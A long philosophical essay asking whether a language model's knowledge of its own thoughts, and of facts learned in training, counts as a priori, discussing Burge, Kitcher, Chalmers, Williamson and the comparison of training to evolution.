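In 1988 Tyler Burge argued that some judgments about one's own thoughts make themselves true. *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quotes one of his examples, "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Nobody can make this judgment without thinking that writing requires concentration, so it cannot be false. The same goes for "I am now thinking that water is wet". When Twin Oscar makes what sounds like the same judgment, he attributes to himself a thought about XYZ, and he does have that thought. Neither twin needs to investigate what makes his thought the thought it is. Burge compares this to perception, where a person can know by sight that there is a barn ahead without first knowing the conditions that make such knowledge possible.

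These examples use "thinking" in Burge's broad sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, to think that p in this sense is just to have some mental state with the content p, whether or not one believes p. Burge's account also covers only present thoughts. Boghossian pointed out that it leaves out the beliefs and desires a person has while thinking about something else, and even current fears, since judging that one is afraid of a flood does not make one afraid.

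A model that writes "I am now thinking that water is wet" does not thereby guarantee that it has the thought it reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* points out that nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet", but this is also true of a label printer. Burge's guarantee concerns thoughts, and it takes several more steps to get from the written sentence to a thought.

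First, the sentence has to express a judgment. A model translating it from French, like a human interpreter, writes it without judging anything about itself. The interpreter presumably has the content *water is wet* in mind, and perhaps the model does too, so the sentence may be true of them in Burge's minimal sense, but neither is reporting anything. In the running example, the user has asked the model what it is thinking, so it is more natural to take the answer as a judgment, if models make judgments at all.

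The judgment must then contain the thought that water is wet, as the sentence contains the words. Burge relied on the phrase "with this very thought" to connect the judgment to that thought. The philosopher T. Parent objects that the phrase ties the judgment only to itself, and suggests relying on structure instead, with the thought about water being literally part of the judgment about that thought. This is plausible for people. In a network, a judgment would be a pattern of activity over long lists of numbers, and a pattern that leads the model to write about having a thought about water might not include a pattern that represents water as wet. Experiments on introspection may help decide whether it does.

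Timing is another complication, because a language model writes one word at a time. After "I am now thinking that", a random draw may settle whether the next word is "water" or "snow", so at that point there may be no thought about water to report. If the model ever thinks that water is wet, it may do so only as it finishes the sentence. People, too, sometimes find out what they think by saying it. Burge claimed only that making the judgment includes having the thought, so this is no objection to him. But the report would be just as true if the model had been occupied with bicycles until then, so the user can't learn from it what was going on in the model when he asked.

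The same run of the model produces both the judgment and the thought, so the report is true whether "I" refers to that run or to the underlying model. It could be false if "I" referred to something else, such as a character whose lines the model was writing.

If the model does make the judgment, and the judgment has the right structure, conditions (a) and (c) of Kitcher's test are easy to meet. Any model with the concepts of water, wetness and thinking could make the judgment, and the judgment would be true whenever a model made it. A corpus from Twin Earth is not a counterexample, because it would not supply the concept of water and so would not count as rich enough. The remaining condition, (b), requires the judgment to be warranted as well as true.

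A judgment that cannot be false might still fall short of knowledge. Brueckner argued that if Oscar knew he was thinking that water is wet, he could infer that he was not having the corresponding Twin Earth thought. But Oscar cannot rule out having the Twin Earth thought just by thinking if somebody may have moved him to Twin Earth in his sleep. The usual answer is that people can know things without ruling out far-fetched possibilities. For a network, some of these possibilities are not far-fetched. Its training text probably includes both British and American recipes, in which "chicory" and "endive" swap meanings. If it judges that it is thinking that chicory is bitter, it may be unable to tell which plant the thought concerns. The judgment is still true, and most externalists concede that people, too, cannot tell such pairs of thoughts apart just by thinking.

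Burge himself explains the warrant by appeal to *critical reasoning*, in which a person assesses her reasons as reasons. She could not do this without knowing what she was thinking, so Burge infers that critical reasoners are entitled to their judgments about their thoughts. If networks pass from thought to thought only by association, as Gottlieb and colleagues suspect, this argument does not entitle them even to judgments that cannot be false. Peacocke has questioned the order of explanation, since these judgments may be able to serve in critical reasoning only because people are already entitled to them. Other philosophers hold that perfect reliability is enough for warrant, and by that standard the network's judgment is warranted.

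Condition (b) also requires the warrant to survive any experience. Kitcher suggested that even someone who deliberately imagines a red patch might lose her warrant for saying so if she had neurological evidence that she was bad at detecting her own mental states. A language model has plenty of evidence against its claims to be thinking, since many people have written that language models do not think, and a user can put that claim into any prompt. If that evidence would deprive the model of its warrant, then by Kitcher's definition the model does not know a priori what it is thinking.

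Casullo argues that the definition is too strict in requiring the warrant to survive every experience. Testimony that a driver often mistakes other buildings for barns could destroy her knowledge that there is a barn ahead, but nobody would conclude that she had known about the barn by testimony. Similarly, experience could destroy a warrant that it did not supply, as Kitcher has since conceded. The encyclopedia entry *knowledge, a priori* adds that people can know empirically what they could also know a priori, as when someone takes a theorem from a textbook. If one textbook can justify her in believing the theorem, another could justify her in disbelieving it, and that would count against a proof she had worked through herself. If a priori warrant need not survive every experience, a model's self-knowledge could be a priori even if reading sceptics about machine thought might later destroy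 it.

Burge's judgment may be a priori even in the strict sense if it is justified by the way it makes itself true, because that justification does not rest on introspective experience. Boghossian and Peacocke say that "I am thinking about which city to visit" is not a priori if "experience" covers every conscious state. But their thinker makes the judgment because she is already thinking about cities, whereas Burge's judgment itself supplies the thought it is about. Their broad reading of "experience" also fits networks badly, because if a network has no conscious states, everything it knows would be a priori, including geography. For networks, "experience" has to mean something closer to taking in information.

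### Reference, location and a conditional

"My word 'water' refers to water" fails (a), unless one considers only corpora that supply the word along with the concept. The sentence looks at least as safe as Burge's judgment, since a network trained on Twin Earth text could also write it and be right, using "water" for XYZ both times. But Kitcher's test applies to the claim that a sentence expresses, and this claim is partly about a word. A corpus entirely in French could supply the concept of water without the English word, and a model trained on it could not truly believe that its word "water" refers to water. Even if the corpora are restricted to those that supply the word, the model learns little from the claim, since it can know that its word "chicory" refers to chicory without knowing which plant that is.

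"I am here now" expresses a different claim for each speaker, place and time, and each of these claims is true. Boghossian and Peacocke note that this raises the question of whether the claim or the sentence is a priori. A model trained on any corpus that taught it to use "I", "here" and "now" properly could use the sentence truly without knowing where it was running. However, whether the sentence is true depends on which time "now" refers to. On a voicemail greeting, "I'm not here now" can be true because "now" refers to the time when the caller listens. If a model's "now" refers to the time when the user reads the answer, the run that produced the answer may already be over, and "I am here now" may be false. If it refers to the time of the computation, the sentence is true. In either case, the sentence concerns the model's location and gives the model no knowledge of what it is thinking.

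According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Rowlands gives up the claim that Oscar knows a priori that he is thinking that water is wet, but holds that Oscar can still know a priori that *if E obtains*, he is thinking that water is wet. Read literally, this conditional is often false, because water still exists when Oscar is thinking about bicycles. It has to be about a thought he is already having, the one he would express as "water is wet". E also has to include a suitable connection between the thinker and water. Otherwise the conditional would be false of Twin Oscar, since water exists on Earth but his thoughts are not about it.

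With these repairs, the conditional meets (c), but its "if" clause excludes no cases. If nobody can have the concept of water unless E obtains, as assumed in the reductio, then every corpus rich enough to supply the concept comes from a world where E obtains. By the same reasoning, "E obtains" itself meets (c), so only the requirement of warrant can stop it from being a priori, and Kitcher leaves warrant to a separate theory. Rowlands's conditional is useful because someone can accept it without any grounds for E. But a model that knew only the conditional would have to establish E before it knew what it was thinking, and its evidence for E would come from the training text.

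### Learning a concept and already having it

Hawthorne's objection, that externalists cannot neatly separate learning a concept from having it, arises from how they argue for externalism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, Burge's arguments begin with people who have a concept but do not know everything about what it applies to. One understands arthritis incompletely, another cannot tell water from a lookalike, and a third holds an eccentric theory about sofas. The arguments work only if these people already have the concepts.

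Suppose Oscar is unsure whether armchairs are sofas, and a furniture dealer tells him that no armchair is a sofa. If the remark completes his concept of a sofa, it plays an enabling role, and he may now know a priori that no armchair is a sofa. If he already had the concept, the remark is testimony, and what he learns from it is empirical. A network's training text contains many such remarks, and it may be impossible to separate those that taught the network a meaning from those that taught it a fact.

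This mainly threatens claims like the one about armchairs. Oscar can judge that he is thinking that sofas are delightful as long as he grasps the concept of a sofa well enough to have the thought, and he does so before he meets the dealer. Some critics doubt that this much grasp is enough for knowledge. Quassim Cassam has suggested that someone unwittingly moved to Twin Earth does not understand her own thoughts well enough to know them, and a very poor grasp of sofas might have the same effect.

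Kitcher's definition covers every life that supplies the concepts, however short, so it does not require a date on which learning stopped. A judgment is a priori only if it is warranted in the poorest of these lives as well as the richest. A copy of a network saved halfway through training is one more case to consider. There may be no sharp line between corpora that supply the concept of water and corpora that don't, but that makes it unclear which thoughts the network can have. It does not make the rest of the training text evidence that the network is having one of them.

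### What freezing the weights changes

As the half-trained copy shows, the date when engineers freeze a network's weights does not separate learning concepts from gathering evidence. Freezing might still seem to matter for another reason, because the network then answers without access to its training text.

In another of Hawthorne's examples, a student learns some laws of nature from a teacher and later uses them to make a prediction. Hawthorne distinguishes a long process, which begins with the lesson, from a short one, which begins when the student retrieves the laws from memory. The short process includes no experience of the teacher. A network's knowledge of geography would count as a priori if we considered only the short process from prompt to answer, as may seem natural when its weights are frozen.

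Hawthorne sees no deep mistake in choosing either process. Casullo responds with the example of a student whose incompetent teacher happens to get one law right. The student knows neither the law nor the prediction he bases on it, even though the short process is the same as before. The lesson affects whether he knows, so it should also count in deciding whether his knowledge is a priori. Similarly, if a network learned a true claim from an anonymous poster's lucky guess, freezing the weights would not turn the guess into knowledge. The choice of process makes no difference to Burge's judgment, which the network did not get from any teacher.

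A network can also learn concepts after its weights are frozen. A user might write that "glorp" is the grey slush at the bottom of his freezer, and a capable model will then use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. The sentence both enables the model to think about glorp and provides evidence that there is slush in the freezer. The model loses the concept when the text is no longer in its input, but until then its judgment that it is thinking that glorp is cold is as secure as its judgment that it is thinking that water is wet.

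Developers can also unfreeze the weights and fine-tune the model. New medical text might both improve its grasp of "arthritis" and add facts about the disease, as the original training did. Developers can even train the model on what to say about itself. If they teach it the name of the company that built it, its knowledge of that name is empirical. But if they train it to answer questions about its thoughts with sentences like Burge's, then in Chalmers's terms the training helps to cause such judgments without helping to justify them.

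The meaning of the model's words may change even if its weights do not. Burge allows that people can acquire the concept of water by communicating with others who have it, and this is presumably how a model trained on text has it, if it does. Such a model depends on other people's usage, which can change. In 2006, for example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Suppose engineers had frozen a language model's weights in 2005. Its word "planet" would now exclude Pluto if the model defers to its current users, but would keep its old meaning if it defers to the people who wrote its training text. Externalism alone does not settle which of these is right.

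The same question arises if someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth. Externalists usually say that his word "water" would slowly come to refer to XYZ as he got used to applying it there. A frozen model does not form new habits, since each conversation starts from the same weights. A copy running on Twin Earth might therefore go on thinking about H2O indefinitely, unless deference to its new users changed what its words meant. Either way, its judgments about what it is currently thinking would remain true.

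*Deference and Self-Knowledge* makes this point about a human traveller called Smith. It also describes what happens if Smith learns that someone has moved him back and forth several times, but doesn't learn when. He can still know what he is thinking now, but he cannot tell what he was thinking last year when he used the word "water". A model could face the same problem if it read an old transcript in which it had written "I am thinking that water is wet". To find out what the sentence meant, it would need to know where it was running and whom it was talking to at the time.

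## The view that what training builds in counts as innate

A zebra foal can run after its mother within minutes of being born. It has had no time to learn how, so evolution must have built the ability in. Someone might say the same about a language model. On this view, the model's life begins when engineers freeze the weights and the first user types a question, and by then it can already write English, do sums and name the capital of France. If training is the model's evolution rather than part of its life, the model learned none of this from its own experience, and all of it is innate.

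This view applies nativism, the belief in innate knowledge, to neural networks. It compares training to evolution rather than to a human upbringing. A schoolgirl's lessons are part of her own past, whereas the escapes from lions that shaped a foal's instincts happened to its ancestors.

### Pretraining as a kind of evolution

The zebra example comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that evolution must somehow encode the wiring of animals' brains in DNA. Nobody knows how to rerun that process, so developers train networks to imitate documents from the internet instead. This training, which he calls "crappy evolution", also produces something with a lot of knowledge and intelligence already in it.

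Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that evolution does not really hand down knowledge. He said human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on something closer to an algorithm for learning. A network's weights, by contrast, are the finished brain. (At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes.) Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining does two separate things, filling the network with facts and building the circuits that let it solve problems and learn from its input. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core".

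The comparison with evolution suits the core much better than it suits the facts. In the same interview, Karpathy likened what is in the weights to "a hazy recollection of what you read a year ago", which is knowledge gained from experience.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that pretraining falls "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution". He said that people get many of their expectations from evolution, whereas models start as random weights and are much more like blank slates. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. The animals of one generation carry out many billions of steps of learning between them, but evolution cannot copy what they learned into their offspring's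 brains, whereas gradient descent stores what a model learns directly in its weights.

None of these people was discussing what justifies a belief. Karpathy was explaining what developers can build, Amodei why models need so much data, and Pope whether AI capabilities might suddenly leap ahead. A nativist has to show that training, like evolution, is over before the knower exists. This is harder to show for a network than for a zebra. A zebra is plainly a different animal from its ancestors, but it is less clear that a half-trained network that can already think about water is a different knower from the finished one.

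A nativist could answer that each conversation is a separate life, since each one starts from the same weights. But Casullo's example of the incompetent teacher shows that the earlier history is still relevant.

Nativists about people usually give a different argument. Noam Chomsky held that children master rules of grammar for which they hear hardly any evidence, so the rules cannot all come from data. His standard example was the rule for moving a verb to the front of a sentence to form a question. By one estimate that King cites, a child hears a relevant example about once every ten days. King adds that language models, by contrast, learn because their data is so rich. A nativist about networks can reply by applying Chomsky's argument to the prompt. If a user types four words and gets back a page of grammatical English, the model cannot have learned the grammar from those four words, so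 it must have had it beforehand. That is true, but it does not settle whether knowledge the model had before the prompt is a priori.

### A model with no experience

A shorter argument does not rely on evolution. A text-only model has never seen, heard or touched anything, and it may not be conscious. If it has no experience at all, everything it knows is trivially independent of experience and therefore a priori.

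If experience has to be conscious, far too much knowledge counts as a priori. An unconscious robot with a camera would know a priori that it was raining. Laurence BonJour uses a broader notion of experience, which Turri quotes in *Contingent A Priori Knowledge*. It includes any process that responds causally to particular, contingent features of the world and yields beliefs about them. Reading a prompt fits this description whether or not the reader feels anything.

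The argument might instead rely on the model's lack of senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, distinguishes three elements in the idea of a sense: input from outside, a kind of rich conscious experience, and picture-like representation. A text model clearly has the first. On his working definition, any one of the three is enough, so text input counts as a sense, though he grants that it might not on stricter definitions.

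He also describes a being to which the argument would apply, a *pure thinker* that can think but has never been able to sense. The closest earlier example in philosophy is Avicenna's floating man, whom God creates fully grown in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and who still affirms that he exists. Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker could do arithmetic, think "I think, therefore I am", know by introspection what it was thinking, and speculate about what caused its thoughts. But it arguably could not have the ordinary concept of water or of Barack Obama, because those concepts require some connection to water and to Obama. A thinker that also reads and writes can get that connection through other people's words. A model therefore has its concept of water only because it takes in text, and taking in text means that it is not a being without experience in BonJour's sense.

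A nativist can still say that the text was not the *model's* experience, since it came during training. But this reply again relies on the comparison with evolution, which the shorter argument was meant to avoid.

### From innate to a priori

Even if the comparison with evolution holds, a built-in belief might fall short of knowledge. Peter Carruthers (1992), in *Is Innate Knowledge Even Possible?*, considers an argument that innate knowledge of the world is impossible. If knowledge is justified true belief, and the believer must possess the justification herself, then an innate belief needs another innate belief to support it. That one needs a third, and so on, but nobody has infinitely many innate beliefs. According to the argument, self-evident beliefs could stop the regress only if they concern nothing beyond their own concepts.

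Carruthers thinks the argument starts from a mistaken definition of knowledge. A small child who watches her father washing up knows what he is doing, although she could not justify her belief. Most adults would soon run out of reasons for their belief about their mother's birthday. Carruthers proposes that knowledge is true belief caused by a reliable process. The process must generally produce true beliefs, and it must be able to distinguish the truth from relevant falsehoods in the case at hand. An innate belief can then be knowledge if the process that built it in was reliable. Natural selection might have been reliable on matters that affected survival, such as whether unsupported objects fall.

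Training does quite well by this standard. If Lyon had been the capital of France, people would have written that it was, and a model trained on their text would have learned to answer "Lyon". Training does worse where many people repeat the same mistake, since a mistake can be as useful for predicting text as a fact.

To conclude that innate knowledge is a priori, a nativist needs the further premise that knowledge is a priori whenever none of the knower's own experience supports it. Given that premise, any innate knowledge that evolution produced is a priori. But philosophers often keep the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) associates the term "a priori" with what people know by intuition and deduction, and treats innate knowledge as a separate category. Turri points out that a person has to think to get a priori knowledge but would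 have innate knowledge from the start. In the dictionary section *apodictic aporetic*, Alan Lacey treats how people came by a belief as a question for psychology and what justifies it as a question for philosophy. An innate belief could have either an a priori or an empirical justification.

John Hawthorne and David Chalmers have discussed cases that test the premise. A woman might be born with a mechanism that gives her true beliefs about the law of gravity before she has dropped anything or met a physicist. Natural selection might have shaped the mechanism, because her ancestors did better when they knew what to expect of falling objects, or it might have arisen by pure luck. Either way, it is reliable, and nothing she has perceived or introspected supports her beliefs. Hawthorne noticed that they would be a priori if "a priori" covers all knowledge sustained by a method that does not involve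 experience. According to *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction*, he did not see this as a problem. Chalmers does not want to count such beliefs as a priori, but he concedes that it is not entirely obvious why they don't fit the definition.

### "Paris is the capital of France"

A trained network would be like this woman, except that its built-in knowledge would cover most of an encyclopedia rather than a little physics. If that knowledge is a priori, then the network knows a priori that Paris is the capital of France and that water boils at 100°C at sea level.

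A determined nativist could accept that a model's trained-in knowledge of geography is a priori. But the term "a priori" would then no longer distinguish the model's geography from its arithmetic, and applying it to the model's self-knowledge would not set that knowledge apart. Chalmers worries that if built-in beliefs count, most truths could be known a priori by somebody, at least without certainty. A model could also know a priori that water exists, which McKinsey thought impossible.

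Hawthorne considered a stricter definition that would exclude the network's belief about Paris. On this definition, someone knows a claim a priori only if every exact duplicate of her would know it too. A duplicate of the network could come together by chance in a world where Lyon is the capital of France. It would wrongly believe that Paris is the capital, so the original does not know a priori that Paris is. But the definition also excludes almost everything else. Hawthorne imagined a gas that makes false claims seem obvious to anyone who breathes it. A woman surrounded by the gas does not know even that all bachelors are men, he suggested, because she could so easily have breathed some in and believed the opposite. Everyone has a possible duplicate surrounded by the gas. Networks face something close to it in real life, since a cleverly misleading prompt can have the same effect and any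 model might receive one next. Chalmers thinks that the gas might destroy the woman's knowledge but would leave her justification intact. That seems right, but the nativist then still has to say what justifies the model's belief about Paris.

Chalmers considers four ways to avoid calling the gravity beliefs a priori. They work differently for a network.

One way is to deny that the beliefs are knowledge, since the woman has no reasons for them. Elliott Sober says in *Innate Knowledge* that two quite different theories of knowledge imply that innate beliefs often fail to be knowledge. Denying that the beliefs are knowledge is plausible when the mechanism that produces them is a matter of luck. If a network's random starting weights happened to produce the answer "Paris", nobody would say it knew the capital of France. The denial is less plausible for evolved mechanisms because, as Chalmers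 says, it might undermine a lot of human knowledge. A trained network resembles the evolved case, since it answers "Paris" because Paris is the capital. If being unable to give reasons means that the network doesn't know this, then people who have forgotten where they learned their capital cities may not know them either.

*Other* subjects' experience might instead justify the belief, which would make it empirical. Chalmers sees something in this but thinks it would need a much more developed theory of how one subject's experience can justify another's belief. In the woman's case, it is hard to say whose experience would do the justifying. Her ancestors may have survived by flinching in time without forming any view about gravity, and natural selection depended just as much on those who flinched too late. A network is a much easier case, because people visited Paris, read the constitution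 or asked somebody who had, and wrote down what they knew. If the model gets their knowledge at all, it does so much as a reader learns from testimony. This seems to be the best explanation of why the model's knowledge of geography is empirical. It does not imply that the model's self-knowledge is empirical too, since none of those writers had any experience of what the model is thinking now. But it helps the nativist only by weakening the comparison with evolution, since animals don't inherit written testimony.

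Perhaps the simplest response, Chalmers suggests, is to treat what the mechanism produces as basic empirical evidence that does not come from experience. The network's belief about Paris would then be like a perceptual belief, something it can start from without an argument, although it has perceived nothing. But this response needs a definition of "empirical" other than "from experience". Defining it as "from contact with the external world" would leave out a lucky mechanism, which needs no such contact. Training does involve contact with the world, if only through what people have written, so this definition correctly classifies the belief about Paris as empirical. However, the same contact gave the network whatever logic it has and its ability to describe its own states. Unless the nativist can distinguish contact that justifies a belief from contact that merely causes it, everything the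 network knows will count as empirical, and she will be back at the argument from origin.

The remaining option is BonJour's positive definition of the a priori as what reason alone can justify. As Turri explains BonJour's view, anyone who properly understands a self-evident claim, such as "two plus two is four", thereby has a reason to think it true. "Paris is the capital of France" is not self-evident, however firmly training builds it in, because someone can understand it fully and have no idea whether it is true.

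This answer depends on what reason is, and *Apriority* describes two main accounts. On the first, a priori justification comes from intuitions, which many supporters take to be states in which something simply *seems* true. This does not obviously exclude the belief that Paris is the capital of France. If a seeming in a network is just a strong inclination to agree, that belief may seem as true to it as any sum. On the second account, the justification comes from understanding. Someone who always refused to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold" would not mean *and* by "and", but someone who thinks that Lyon is the capital can still mean Paris by "Paris", so this account does exclude geography. It still needs some further restriction, as an example that *Apriority* takes from Paul Boghossian shows. He made up a concept, *flurg*, which nobody fully understands unless she infers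 directly from the axioms of arithmetic that some numbers are flurg, and from that infers Fermat's last theorem. The inference never leads from truth to falsehood, but it plainly doesn't justify anyone in believing the theorem. A network that has memorised famous results might make similar leaps, and they would not count as reasoning just because training built them in.

On the positive definition, introspection is not reason, so most of the model's knowledge of its own thoughts would not be a priori. In the wide sense of "a priori", introspection counts alongside reason, so the model's self-knowledge could qualify if the model can introspect. Burge's self-verifying judgments might qualify on either reading, since understanding one is enough to see that it is true. They are contingent, but Turri argues that contingent claims can be a priori. In his example, Sam considers whether the most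 unlikely possible event is happening now, and she can know just by understanding the question that it isn't. Whether the ability to make the judgment is innate doesn't matter in any of these cases.

### What is there before training

A nativist might have a stronger case with what is present before training, since none of it was learned from data. An untrained network has an architecture and random weights, and it is already more disposed to learn some things than others. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is there in the neural network before learning happens ?*, collects some of the evidence. When researchers train two networks from different random weights on the same data, the same kinds of function tend to be easy or hard for both to learn. Networks often learn smooth, slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which researchers call *spectral bias*. Random weights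 also tend to produce simpler functions more often than complicated ones.

The post also discusses the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let g(x) be the gradient of f(x), which lists how much that output would change if each weight changed slightly. The kernel for two inputs is

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′),

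where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If K is large, a small training step on x′ will also change the output for x a good deal. If it is zero, the step will hardly affect x. Engineers can calculate K before training starts, so the network already treats some inputs as similar before it has learned anything about them. The theory is most exact for infinitely wide networks, in which K stays the same throughout training. In real networks it usually changes as they learn.

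The author compares all this to Leibniz's image of a block of marble whose veins suit it to one statue more than another. Leibniz used the veins to illustrate innate ideas, but a network's veins do not amount to knowledge. A tendency to learn smooth functions first is neither true nor false. It may be fortunate in a world where smooth patterns are common, much as people are fortunate in the similarities they notice, but the network does not believe that the world is smooth just because it has this tendency. As King notes, Quine assumed that people have an innate sense of which things resemble each other, because nobody could learn from examples without one. Quine did not think that this sense was enough for language, let alone for knowledge of any fact.

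Some innate knowledge might exist only as a potential that experience brings out. Sober describes birds that sing their species' song even if they grow up in silence, and others that sing it only after hearing it. In the second kind, hearing the song may trigger one the bird already had. Training does not trigger "Paris" this way, because the same starting weights, trained on text from a world where Lyon was the capital of France, would produce a network that outputs "Lyon". The *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which the forum post also mentions, does not change this. According to this hypothesis, a large random network already contains a small part that could learn the task well by itself, and training is partly a matter of finding that part. But the part still has to learn, and it could learn "Lyon" as easily as "Paris".

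Before training, then, a network has no beliefs about France, and none about itself either, since it has no thoughts for such beliefs to be about. Its architecture does contain connections that self-knowledge could later use. In a typical language model, later layers receive the results of earlier ones, and the attention mechanism gives the model access to some of what it computed for previous words. Engineers put these connections in before the model sees any data. They are a little like the nerves from a newborn's stomach to its brain, which will one day help it know that it is hungry. Training determines whether the model uses these connections to find out what it is thinking, or only to predict what somebody in its position would say.

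## The view that the distinction marks nothing deep

The three views so far differ on whether a network's self-knowledge is a priori, but they all assume that the answer matters. Williamson (2024), in *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?*, argues that it matters very little. He accepts that a priori and empirical knowledge differ, and that people who have seen a few examples mostly agree on how to classify new ones. But a shop can also sort its bicycles into red ones and the rest, and painting a red one green moves it to the other group without changing anything important about it. Williamson thinks the difference between a priori and empirical knowledge can be similarly superficial, even in clear cases.

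### Nine inches and nineteen centimetres

He published his first example in 2007. Suppose a woman has learned the words "inch" and "centimetre" separately, by practising on things she could see. She can roughly judge short distances by eye in either unit, but she has never learned to convert one into the other. Someone shows her two marks close together and asks whether, if the gap had been nine inches or more, it would have been at least nineteen centimetres. She pictures the marks nine inches apart, judges the imagined gap in centimetres, and says yes.

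She is right, since nine inches is 22.86 centimetres. Her estimate could be a sixth too low and still be above nineteen, so even a moderately good eye makes her reliable here. Williamson says that she knows the answer.

Her past experience did more than enable her to understand the question, since someone else might understand both words but have had too little practice to judge the distance. Her experience left her with a skill, but it doesn't seem to be her evidence, because she recalls no ruler and doesn't reason from any general fact about lengths. Williamson concludes that experience can have a role that is more than enabling but less than evidential.

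This makes her knowledge hard to classify. If it is a priori because no stored evidence supports it, then by the same rule she can know a priori that marks nine inches apart would be further apart than the front and back legs of an ant. She can judge that by picturing it too, but it is plainly a fact about ants that people find out by looking. If her knowledge is empirical because experience did more than give her the concepts, then much of philosophy may be empirical too. Most philosophers think it is a priori that whoever knows something believes it. Some people who understood the words "know" and "believe" as well as anyone have denied it, and Williamson suggests that small differences in the cases people have met might be enough to decide whether they accept it.

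In *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* (2013), Williamson chose two examples that are even more alike. Norman has learned the words "crimson" and "red" separately, from samples. He imagines something crimson, sees that it is red, and concludes that all crimson things are red. He then imagines a recent volume of the reference book *Who's Who*, sees that it is red, and concludes that all recent volumes are red. He reaches both conclusions in almost exactly the same way, yet most philosophers would call the first a priori knowledge and the second empirical.

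### Checking a proof

In his 2024 paper, Williamson turns to mathematical proof because picturing colours and lengths may seem a marginal way of getting a priori knowledge. A mathematician writes down a long argument and checks it the next morning. At one point she has written "If A, C" and "A", and then "C". She recognises this by sight as an instance of the rule *modus ponens*, much as a chess grandmaster recognises a pattern on the board. She would miss it if the argument were in a language whose word for "if" she didn't know.

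Someone checking a step in a proof could also do it with her eyes shut, but Williamson argues that she would then be applying the same recognition skill to formulas she imagined instead of formulas she saw. She also could not hold a long proof in her head. If she learned that she had been hallucinating for part of the morning, she would no longer know whether the steps fitted together.

One might object that the marks on the page only give her access to the real proof, which is abstract. Williamson replies that the point of a formal proof is that a machine can check it by its form alone. To check whether X, Y and Z are an instance of modus ponens, with X as the "if" sentence, a computer tests whether X is the same string of symbols as (Y → Z), without using any information about what Y and Z mean.

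Williamson rejects Quine's attempt to classify all knowledge as empirical, and he does not conclude that mathematics is empirical. He allows that people may have a great deal of innate mental structure, but he doubts that they have a special faculty for the a priori, since it would have used energy and done little to help anyone survive. This argument is weaker for networks. A network's training text contains many proofs, so gradient descent might well produce machinery just for predicting them.

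In *Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori*, Boghossian (2020) discusses an earlier version of the example, in which the mathematician reads someone else's proof. He thinks there are only two possibilities. If she takes any step on the author's authority, she knows the theorem partly by testimony, so her knowledge is empirical. If she sees for herself that each step follows, her knowledge is a priori, and her eyesight does not justify it.

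Both possibilities have counterparts in a language model that writes out its reasoning and takes its own earlier words as input. It might write "C" because C follows, or because proofs in its training text usually continue that way. The second is at least a little like accepting a step on authority. Someone reading the finished proof could not tell which had happened.

### What the weights keep

Williamson does not discuss trained networks. The closest he comes is a remark that inputs can modify a computer's program, after which it may have no outputs that are independent of its inputs. But his description of the woman with the good eye fits a network even better than it fits her. At each step of training, the computer works out from some text how to adjust the weights, makes the adjustment and moves on to other text. If w₀ is the list of starting weights and d₁, d₂ and so on are the adjustments,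 the finished network has the weights

w = w₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

After training, only the total of the adjustments to the network's weights remains, and it doesn't show which text produced which adjustment. The woman might remember a ruler she once used if she tried, but a network that has learned to follow modus ponens has no list of the passages it learned from. It therefore seems to be an extreme case of a skill without stored evidence.

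The inches example suits language models badly, because their training text states that an inch is 2.54 centimetres and they can multiply. The ant example is better, because hardly anyone except philosophers discussing Williamson has ever written that two marks nine inches apart would be further apart than an ant's legs. A model can still answer correctly, presumably by drawing on many sentences about ants and about inches in its training text, none of which it needs to have retained.

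However, weights hold facts as well as skills. Models can recite some passages that were common in their training text, and the experiment in which researchers edited a network to place the Eiffel Tower in another city suggests that particular facts are stored in particular parts of a network. A person who has forgotten who taught her that Paris is the capital of France still knows it empirically. Similarly, the training text may have been the network's evidence even if the network keeps no record of it as the source. Williamson's intermediate role requires an answer that comes from a skill and was not itself stored, which is hard to establish in a network because the same weights hold both skills and facts.

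Sgaravatti (2020), in *Experience and reasoning*, defends Williamson by arguing that whether an intellectual skill can justify beliefs depends on the experiences through which a person acquired it. If the same is true of networks, the quality of the training text affects whether a model's skill at logic gives it knowledge, even if none of the text is evidence for logic. Anyone who still calls that knowledge a priori has to explain why this kind of dependence on experience doesn't make it a posteriori.

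### What would undermine the belief

Chalmers asked whether past experience helps to justify a belief or merely causes it. Experience helps to justify the judgment about the ant, so that judgment is empirical. He says that whether the judgment about centimetres is empirical depends on what she means by "centimetre". If she means whatever length people around her call a centimetre, she is relying on evidence about how they talk, and the judgment is empirical. If she thinks of a centimetre as a certain visible length, experience may have given her the idea without justifying the judgment, which could then be a priori.

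By this standard, a model trained only on text would have to judge the distance empirically even if its training text never gave the conversion factor. It has never seen a length, so its word "centimetre" presumably means what it meant to the people who wrote that text. A model also trained on images might be different. Chalmers's question makes sense for any inference a network draws, but nobody can answer it by inspecting the weights. Even if the training text justified one inference and merely caused another, both would result from accumulated adjustments to the weights.

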